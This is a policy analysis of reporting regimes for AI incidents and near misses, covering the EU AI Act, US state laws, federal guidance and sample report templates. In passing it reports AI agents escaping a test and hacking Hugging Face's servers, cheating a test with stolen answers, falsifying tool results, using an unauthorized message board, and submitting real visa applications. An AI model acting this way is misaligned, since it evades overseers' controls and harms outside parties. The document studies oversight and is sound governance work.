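Workers can lose trust in an established program too. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had joined this one, but its unions temporarily pulled out during a contract dispute and after Amtrak introduced a strict zero-tolerance safety policy. In April 2016, while they were out, an Amtrak train near Chester, Pennsylvania, hit a backhoe on the track at 99 miles per hour, killing two workers and injuring 39 other people. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and argued that a program like this one could have prevented the accident.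 Many of the conditions involved rule violations by workers, who had good reason not to report them under the zero-tolerance policy.

According to an FRA analysis that CBS News cites, accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railroads after they joined the program, compared with 3% at other railroads over the same period. But railroads chose whether to join, and those that did may have been working on safety in other ways, so the program may account for only part of the drop.

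*AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder* describes a bill from February 2026 that would make Amtrak and all the largest freight railroads take part in the program for two years. A law like this could get many more railroads to join, but two years may not be long enough for workers to start trusting it.

### What happens when the law requires reports

US data breach laws provide some of the best evidence about mandatory reporting, because the states adopted different rules at different times. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compares each state that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of states that had not. Kesari chose the weights so that the mix's rate of identity-theft complaints closely matched the state's rate before the rule. Any later gap between the two rates is an estimate of the rule's effect.

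| Rule | Average change in identity-theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Companies must report stolen encrypted data if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Companies must tell the state attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must tell customers within a set time | −9.3% |
| Companies must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Companies must tell customers (the basic rule) | −5.6% |
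| Customers can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | +4.9% |

Requiring companies to report to a regulator was associated with a larger fall than the basic duty to tell customers. This may be because a regulator can investigate a company, while a customer who receives a letter can do little more than watch a bank account, but Kesari cannot tell from the data.

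A study by Sullivan and Maniff also linked notices to regulators with less identity theft, which makes this result more believable. But according to Kesari, the earlier study reached the opposite conclusions about time limits, encrypted data and low-risk breaches. All the percentages also depend on how many victims complain, and many never do.

Complaints rose where companies had to disclose low-risk breaches, the closest thing in this study to near misses, possibly because people who receive too many harmless warnings stop reading them. Alternatively, the notices may have made people more alert and more likely to complain, though Kesari found little evidence for this. The result is a reason not to tell every customer about every near miss. It provides little evidence about confidential reports to experts, because these notices went to the public.

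Companies can also ignore the law. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2023 Annual Data Breach Report* (2024), the Center's chief executive calls the US system for alerting consumers broken because businesses underreport breaches or don't report them at all. Vague deadlines make this easier. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) found that only 20 states set a deadline in days for telling consumers. Most state laws use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay," which are hard to enforce.

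A vague definition of what to report makes it even easier to stay silent. Gailmard and colleagues recount that Congress amended US law in 1974 to make carmakers report defects that endanger safety. Under such a rule, the company has to decide whether a fault is dangerous. If an engine sometimes cuts out on the highway, engineers could call this a safety defect or an inconvenience, and only the first is likely to lead to an expensive recall. In 2000 Congress also required carmakers to send the regulator information about injuries and deaths linked to their cars, which let the regulator look for dangerous defects without waiting for the company to admit to one.

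A death is a much clearer trigger for a reporting rule than a "defect," because a company can argue for years about whether a fault is a defect. Near misses involve no deaths or injuries, so a rule requiring AI developers to report them would need some other plain fact as its trigger, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline.

### How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

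One company's report can persuade others to look for similar problems. Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found incidents of its own. After OpenAI's disclosure, journalists and officials knew what to ask other developers, so staying silent became riskier. Admitting to an incident was probably also less embarrassing once OpenAI had done so.

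Other disclosures came late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system, waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside lab. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

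OpenAI later apologized to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Companies do have a legitimate reason to wait, because early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic had to withdraw much of what it said in July about why its models had misbehaved. But this only justifies delaying the explanation, not the warning, because a government that knows about a breach can check its systems and change its passwords before anyone understands why the agent did it.

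Google's delay matters most to other developers and testing labs, which might otherwise have checked their own tests two months earlier. It also illustrates Kaplow and Shavell's point that a confession should reduce the penalty more when the police have less evidence. By that standard, a company that discloses an incident after a reporter calls deserves little credit. Both companies would also have missed the ten-day reporting limit for pilots. That limit is useful because it rewards speed, whereas a company with no deadline can always find a reason to investigate for another week.

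OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the European Union's AI Office, though it is unclear whether the law required this. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other developers might conclude that reporting only brings trouble. The intrusion became public anyway, so silence would probably not have kept regulators away. But a developer that alone knows about a blocked upload might well decide, wrongly, to stay silent.

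### What happens when people score the counts

Regulators, insurers or journalists who receive reports from several developers will want to compare them, but treating a low number of reports as good discourages developers from looking for near misses. Suppose two developers each have 200 near misses a year. One searches its logs carefully and reports 160, while the other barely looks and reports 20. The second would appear eight times as safe, and the first could match its count the next year by switching off most of its monitors.

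NASA takes the opposite view of a high count. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, it calls the large number of reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture." This is reasonable if pilots get no reward for reporting more often. (It is also only part of the explanation, since air traffic was recovering from the pandemic.)

If developers earned a better score for sending more reports, they could easily produce them, since a classifier that blocks thousands of harmless requests a day could generate thousands of reports. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a week, five of them serious, and the agency's analysts have time to read 500 chosen at random. The analysts would have a 77% chance of missing all five serious reports. Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad rules on what to report can overwhelm an agency in this way.

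A fairer score would be the share of incidents found by outsiders that the developer had already reported. If website owners found 50 intrusion attempts by a developer's agents, and the developer had already reported 40 of them, its score would be 80%. Wei and Heim cite a study that made a similar estimate for aviation and found that about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Looking harder for incidents could raise a developer's score but not lower it, and filing many trivial reports would not improve it. But outsiders mostly notice obvious problems and will never see most blocked actions, so the score would be more useful for harm events and lucky escapes than for safeguard catches.

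### The argument over safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report to punish the person or company that made it. Shrishak wants a near-miss system for AI that follows aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent or engaged in misconduct.

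Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests that this protection weakens the incentive to be careful only slightly for near misses, but much more for harm events. In the earlier example, hiding the blocked leak carried an average penalty of $500, so waiving that penalty barely changes the developer's incentive. Waiving the penalty for an actual leak would remove an average cost of $200,000. The aviation rules are consistent with this, since they protect a pilot who reports an honest mistake but not one who has an accident.

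Critics worry that a safe harbor would let people escape responsibility. The large freight railroads have argued that "repeat offenders" among their own workers could take advantage of the program. In the CBS News article, Vince Verna, a union official who took part in the failed talks on membership, says that railroad representatives call it a "get-out-of-jail-free" program, and he replies that "it's a don't-shoot-the-messenger program."

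That reply is convincing if the safe harbor protects the report but not everything the company does afterward. Suppose a developer reports in March that its agent keeps trying to upload customer files, does nothing about it, and leaks a file in June. The regulator could not fine the developer for what it reported in March, but it could still punish the June leak, and the customers could still sue. The FAA's five-year condition already denies the waiver to repeat offenders.

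A harder question is whether the regulator may use the March report to prove that the developer knew about the danger. If it may, the developer's lawyers will advise against reporting near misses at all, but forbidding this use lets a developer ignore a known fault at slightly less legal risk. NASA largely avoids this problem by destroying the original reports, which favors learning over punishment.

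Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. An agency that relies on voluntary reports might go easy on developers to keep the reports coming. METR felt a similar pressure when it investigated OpenAI. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect because the public cannot see what the agency knew.

Supporters of a safe harbor can answer that aviation reduces this danger by separating the collection of reports from enforcement. NASA collects the reports and needs the goodwill of the people who file them, but the power to punish those people belongs to the FAA. The public database also lets outsiders look for hazards that both agencies have neglected.

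Removing names from reports protects AI developers less than it protects pilots. There are many pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of the agent or the test might be enough to identify the developer. An agency could leave out more details or publish them later, but other developers would then learn less.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite system. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could then investigate the model and make all relevant developers improve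 their safeguards.

This definition leaves developers less room to dismiss an event as trivial, because they have already written down what should not happen. But a developer could still keep quiet about an event that only its own staff saw. Sattison attributes nuclear plants' reliable reporting partly to permanent inspectors, so a 24-hour rule without inspectors would probably work less well.

Regulators can use more than one reporting system. Wei and Heim note that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each. Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and keeping other reports voluntary.

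The threat of a penalty can make developers report a break-in or a leak, because outsiders have a fair chance of discovering one. Outsiders have almost no chance of discovering a blocked upload, so the threat would have little effect there, and regulators would lose little by offering a safe harbor to developers that report one. Developers still need a reason to spend two days of an engineer's time on the report, and access to other developers' reports might be enough. If it isn't, inspectors could read a sample of the logs and punish only the developers that had hidden something.

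## What the law requires and what a useful report would contain

When a monitor blocks a dangerous upload, the developer usually has no legal duty to tell anyone, because the main AI incident laws in Europe and the United States mostly require a report only after serious harm. The report forms also leave out most of what a reader would need to judge a safeguard.

### What triggers a report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A "serious incident" triggers both duties. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental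 rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a company two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for Article 55 reports similar to those in Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

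Three American states have passed laws of their own: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
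- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The laws reserve this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, these laws don't require the developer to report the theft.

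| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
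| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

Requiring reports only after harm has occurred fits poorly with one of the EU's own aims. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks. If authorities hear about a faulty system only after it has hurt someone, the warning comes too late for that person and can only help protect others. Companies also face no penalty under the reporting rules for hiding near misses. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine for breaking those rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million for hiding a serious incident.

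In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop it, correct the problem and notify the authorities, even if the content hasn't harmed anybody. Providers in China might therefore have to report some safeguard catches, but the rule is about what a model writes, so it would fit an agent's actions poorly.

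The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### When a model deceives its developer

The state laws' clause on deception applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk."

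A developer probably doesn't have to report it if a coding agent breaks a program and then falsifies its account of the work so that nobody notices. The deception was unprompted, but a hidden coding error does little to make a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose instead that the agent tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and conceals the attempt, but a network filter stops it. This probably meets every condition, so a few of the most alarming attempts that safeguards stop are already reportable. If the agent tries the same thing openly, the clause arguably doesn't apply, although the danger is much the same.

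Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether the conditions hold. It is hard to establish what a model was trying to hide, or how much one can learn from an event about future catastrophes, and a report is meant to start that investigation. The clause may also discourage developers from looking for deception, since a developer that never looks will seldom find any to report.

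When the laws do apply, they require a report that Arnold and Llerena describe as little more than the date and a brief summary.

### The federal process that began in October

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when an agent breaks out of its controls, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House began demanding such reports anyway.

Anthropic had just told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model found and used the real form when the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

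On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, declared that notifying the government was "not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not make clear what would happen to companies that did not report. A few days later the task force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process.

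Three federal agencies then published much broader definitions than those in the state laws. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and this undermines its operator's rules, controls or security. It doesn't matter whether the action affects anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

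The terms are easy to confuse because many control *incidents* harm nobody, which makes them near misses in the usual sense. The visa applications look like a control incident. The invented case in which a monitor blocked an agent's attempt to upload a customer file would be a control near-miss. If an attacker had hidden instructions in a document to make the agent attempt the upload, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and these definitions would not cover it.

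These practices are voluntary and include notifying the government. Hoefer describes channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. So failing to report carries no penalty under the broadest definition in American policy, while the state laws can penalize it for only a few events.

The federal approach was still changing in late 2026:

- In November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's news item. Michael was still working with developers on a standard way to report.
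- NIST, the federal standards agency, listed the sharing of incident information among areas for future work in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).
- On December 3 the Justice Department told companies that it expects them to detect problems quickly and fix them. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department repeatedly said it would not create a new legal regime for AI.

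### How the law handled the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Yet the incident looked like an obvious case for state laws to cover, if they were meant to catch serious warnings.

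Nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena worked through its conditions in July. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This might count as deceiving OpenAI, or the agents might just have used every means available. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, but not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the incident was far from causing mass injury.

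METR later found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, which may strengthen the argument about deception. This is much weaker evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe, which the clause also requires.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but experts disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear, because the intrusion caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

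The EU investigation has so far consisted of requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Office is asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The agents escaped during testing, which some lawyers argue is covered by the Act's exemption for research.

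The Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about three weeks after the intrusion. On October 9, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Accounts from the end of November mention an open investigation but no finding or fine.

American officials have relied on more general powers. In September, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that a Republican-led Senate investigation had begun. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had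 violated consumer protection law. The main federal hacking law is harder to use, because prosecutors must prove that someone gained access intentionally, and no one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

All of these inquiries began after the incident became public. The warnings before it were even further from triggering a mandatory report. The table applies each set of definitions to several events, and some of the answers are judgment calls.

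| Event | State laws | EU AI Act | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor blocks the upload of a customer file | No report | No report | Control near-miss |
| OpenAI's staff find agents using an unauthorized message board | Probably no report | No report | Control incident |
| A model submits real visa applications | No report | Probably no report | Control incident |
| Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | No report, according to California officials | Disputed | Control incident |
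| A stranger downloads the customer file | No report | Possibly, if it breaches data protection law | Control incident |

Even the download of the customer file, which is plainly a harm event, would not count as a critical safety incident under the state laws. (Older laws on data breaches might still require the company to notify its customers.)

The deadline for reporting matters as well as the definition of what must be reported. Suppose a law had covered near misses, and OpenAI had reported the message board that its staff recognized on June 27. A 72-hour deadline would have made the report due on June 30, 11 days before the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have made it due on July 12, the day after they began. The earlier report would have helped only if someone at the agency had read it promptly and asked OpenAI to stop the tests.

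A short reporting deadline does not speed up detection. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have affected only the last few days of that delay. A report should therefore give separate dates for when an event happened, when the developer found it and when the developer told the people affected.

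### Whether near misses should be mandatory

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The public learned about the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose them. GovAI takes this as evidence that the reporting laws cannot be relied on to reveal incidents. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious near misses, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise.

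According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University go further and favor mandatory reporting of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses. One argument for this is that some harms look trivial until someone adds them up. If 2,000 companies each notice three wrong payments by the same model in a year, none of them has much reason to report anything, but the 6,000 wrong payments together probably indicate a fault in the model.

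The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers voluntary channels for near misses and precursors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives several reasons:

- Broad definitions produce so many reports that regulators may overlook the important ones.
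- Companies will interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody can compare their reports.
- If sharing a warning with other companies can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will share less.
- A short deadline can force a company to explain an event before it understands the cause.

The Forum's members have an interest in the answer because they would have to file the mandatory reports. But the concern about too many reports is reasonable, and independent researchers such as Gailmard and colleagues share it.

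The Forum can also point to a working alternative, an agreement its members have had since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The Forum's brief came out two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was not part of the agreement. Even if OpenAI had told the other members about the message board, Hugging Face would not necessarily have heard.

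People also disagree about how reporting would affect lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that reports could expose companies to litigation and that sweeping requirements might produce a lot of useless information. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replies that a company that reports incidents and learns from them has written evidence that it acted reasonably. Both could be right, because a report helps a developer that fixed the fault but hurts one that did nothing.

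#### Full reports for severe cases, counts for the rest

Jeanmarie proposes a compromise in which reports would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but voluntary for near misses. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but OpenAI could still have chosen not to report the message board.

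Another option is to require a full report for each severe near miss and only regular counts for the rest. Suppose ten developers each confirm 400 near misses a quarter, of which three are severe, and an analyst needs four hours to study a full report. Studying full reports on all 4,000 near misses would take 16,000 hours a quarter, the work of about 32 analysts. Studying only the 30 severe cases would take 120 hours. If each developer's summary of the remaining cases took 20 hours to study, the total would be 320 hours, which one analyst could manage.

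Arnold and Llerena support much of this approach. They want laws to let companies combine and anonymize reports, and file many of them periodically. If a fast report would interfere with stopping an incident, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. They would also let agencies change what is reportable, since a type of event becomes less informative once everyone understands it.

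The weak point is the word "severe", which developers can dispute as easily as carmakers disputed "defect". A law could instead list plain facts, such as whether an agent left an isolated test environment or reached another organization's system, or whether only one barrier remained. The message board would probably qualify if the list also included agents communicating when the setup was supposed to prevent it.

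No version of this compromise covers AI systems without a large developer behind them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, calls for independent reporting on open models and agents too. It cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. The developer of such a model cannot monitor what it does on other people's machines, so the developer's count would not include that activity.

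### What existing templates ask for

Sidhu and colleagues compared three report templates, and each reflects a different idea of what reports are for.

The European Commission's template mostly serves to open a case. The company identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version, then describes what went wrong and the likely cause. It can leave the definitive cause to a final report. This suits an emergency, but brief answers to open questions are hard to compare, and the template is vague in places. For example, an incident's "end date" could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped.

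The OECD asks for more about how people were using the system, how autonomously it worked and whether several systems interacted. It separates direct causes from contributing factors and has categories for human error, misuse and overreliance on AI. CSET proposes collecting detailed technical documents about the model and more about the harm, such as how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. This information would help an investigator more than a regulator who has to decide within an hour whether an event is urgent.

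Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. A company would file an initial report, link later reports to it, and mark some answers as known, estimated or unknown. This is an improvement because the company can report quickly without pretending to know the cause. Arnold and Llerena's idea of a short first notice would fit easily into this template.

But the template was designed for reporting harm. The company must say who or what was affected and how, even if the upload was blocked and nobody was affected. The end date is the day the system returned to normal, but in a near miss the system may have worked normally throughout.

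More importantly, the new template has no fields for exposure, coverage, how the company found the event, which safeguard stopped it or how many barriers were left. The elements that Sidhu and colleagues discuss in the other three templates (timeline, systems involved, cause and impact) also omit most of this information. In their separate monitoring guidelines, they do advise companies to record false positives and changes to detection thresholds. A company that followed this advice would already have some of the missing figures, but the report form would have no fields for them.

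Events involving many agents fit the Commission's draft template especially badly. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the template for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, and no single agent's transcript would have explained what they were doing together.

### One record and one quarterly summary

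Here is how a developer might report the blocked upload if it occurred on May 12. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial, sent May 14 | Known |
| Event | An agent writing a sales report tried to upload a customer file to a public site | Known |
| Happened, detected | May 12 at 10:02, detected immediately | Known |
| How found | Live monitor; a reviewer confirmed it at 14:30 | Known |
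| Layer that caught it | Monitor that checks each action before it runs | Known |
| Barriers left | One network filter, which fails about 20% of the time in tests | Estimated |
| What the agent did next | Tried two other sites; the monitor blocked both and ended the run | Known |
| Actual harm | None | Known |
| Possible harm | 4,000 people's names and addresses made public | Known |
| Severity | Severe: personal data of more than 1,000 people, with one barrier left | Estimated |
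| Test or real use | Real use; the reviewer checked that the customers were real | Known |
| Exposure | 9 million runs of this version since April 2 | Known |
| Coverage | The monitor checked 98% of those runs | Known |
| Suspected cause | The agent could read customer files and send files outside, but needed only the first | Estimated |

Several of these fields prevent mistakes. The entry on what the agent did next shows that this was one event, not three, and that the block prevented the leak instead of just delaying it. The entry on barriers shows that the chance of a leak would have been about one in five if the monitor had missed the upload. The suspected cause suggests removing the permission to send files outside, a fix that doesn't depend on the monitor.

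A single record can't show how common such events are, so the developer would also send a quarterly summary of all unauthorized actions by its agents, including minor ones. Again, the figures are invented.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40 million runs | 60 million runs |
| Coverage | 95% | 98% |
| Flags from all monitors | 900 | 2,000 |
| Test cases removed | 310 | 600 |
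| False positives removed | 400 | 959 |
| **Confirmed cases** | **190** | **441** |
| Stopped by the live monitor | 130 | 392 |
| Found later in log reviews | 60 | 49 |
| Minor, serious and severe cases | 178, 10 and 2 | 420, 18 and 3 |
| Cases with no barrier left | 9 | 4 |
| Cases reported by staff or customers | 24, of which monitors had flagged 11 | 20, of which monitors had flagged 17 |
| Planted cases caught | 100 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
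| Changes in detection | None | New monitor from April 1 |

Taken together, the rows suggest that the agents behaved better in the second quarter, but a journalist who saw only the confirmed cases would conclude that they behaved more than twice as badly. In the first quarter, the monitors covered 95% of runs and caught half of the planted cases, so 190 confirmed cases suggest about 400 in total (190 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 0.5). In the second quarter, they covered 98% of runs and caught 90% of the planted cases, so 441 confirmed cases suggest about 500 (441 ÷ 0.98 ÷ 0.9). The number of runs grew by half, so the estimated rate fell from 10 to about 8.3 cases per million runs. The estimated number of missed cases fell much further, from 210 to 59.

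These estimates depend on the quality of the planted cases, but reports from staff and customers offer a rough check. Monitors had flagged 46% of the reported cases in the first quarter and 85% in the second, close to the rates expected from the planted cases and coverage. This check is far from conclusive because there were only 44 reports, and such reports are usually biased toward obvious problems.

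The developer could make a better comparison by running the new monitor over the old records. Suppose it finds 342 cases in January–March, instead of 190. Over the runs that the monitors covered, that is 9.0 cases per million, compared with 7.5 in April–June. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. So the agents probably did take fewer unauthorized actions per run, at least of the kinds that the new monitor can recognize. (Their tasks might also have become easier, which the summary cannot show.)

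Separating live catches from log reviews is also informative, because the first quarter's total of confirmed cases includes 60 actions that log reviews found and no safeguard stopped. A developer that published only the total would be taking credit for preventing those actions.

### What privacy and security keep out of a report

The most useful evidence about an AI near miss is often the full transcript, which may contain a customer's files or someone's private conversation. Removing the names doesn't always protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. They also acknowledge that two of their own principles conflict, because the less data a company keeps, the harder it is to trace what went wrong.

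The invented record avoids most of the problem by giving the number of customers instead of the file. The developer could store the transcript under tight access controls so an investigator could request it later. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, and according to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs. Without such rules, a company might delete the transcript for good privacy reasons before anyone realized it mattered.

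Small numbers can identify people too. If a public summary lists one severe case at a hospital in Vermont, readers may be able to work out which hospital. The developer could give the exact entry to the regulator and publish a broader category, such as "one to five cases in health care."

Security limits what developers can say about the safeguards themselves. Other developers need to know that a type of monitor has a weakness, but a detailed public description would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Detection figures are sensitive for the same reason. In the example, announcing in March that the monitors missed half of the planted cases would have encouraged attackers. Publishing the figure after the new monitor had replaced the old one would be much safer.

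Different readers need different versions of a report. The regulator could receive the full record, other developers could receive the cause and the fix without the customer's identity, and the public could receive a quarterly summary with the most sensitive figures delayed. A company with vulnerable software would need an immediate warning, even if it did not belong to an industry group.

Some laws make this kind of sharing harder than it needs to be. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that limit what states can share about companies' internal use of AI, because the federal government is usually better able to judge threats to national security. The EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries, but only those that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them.
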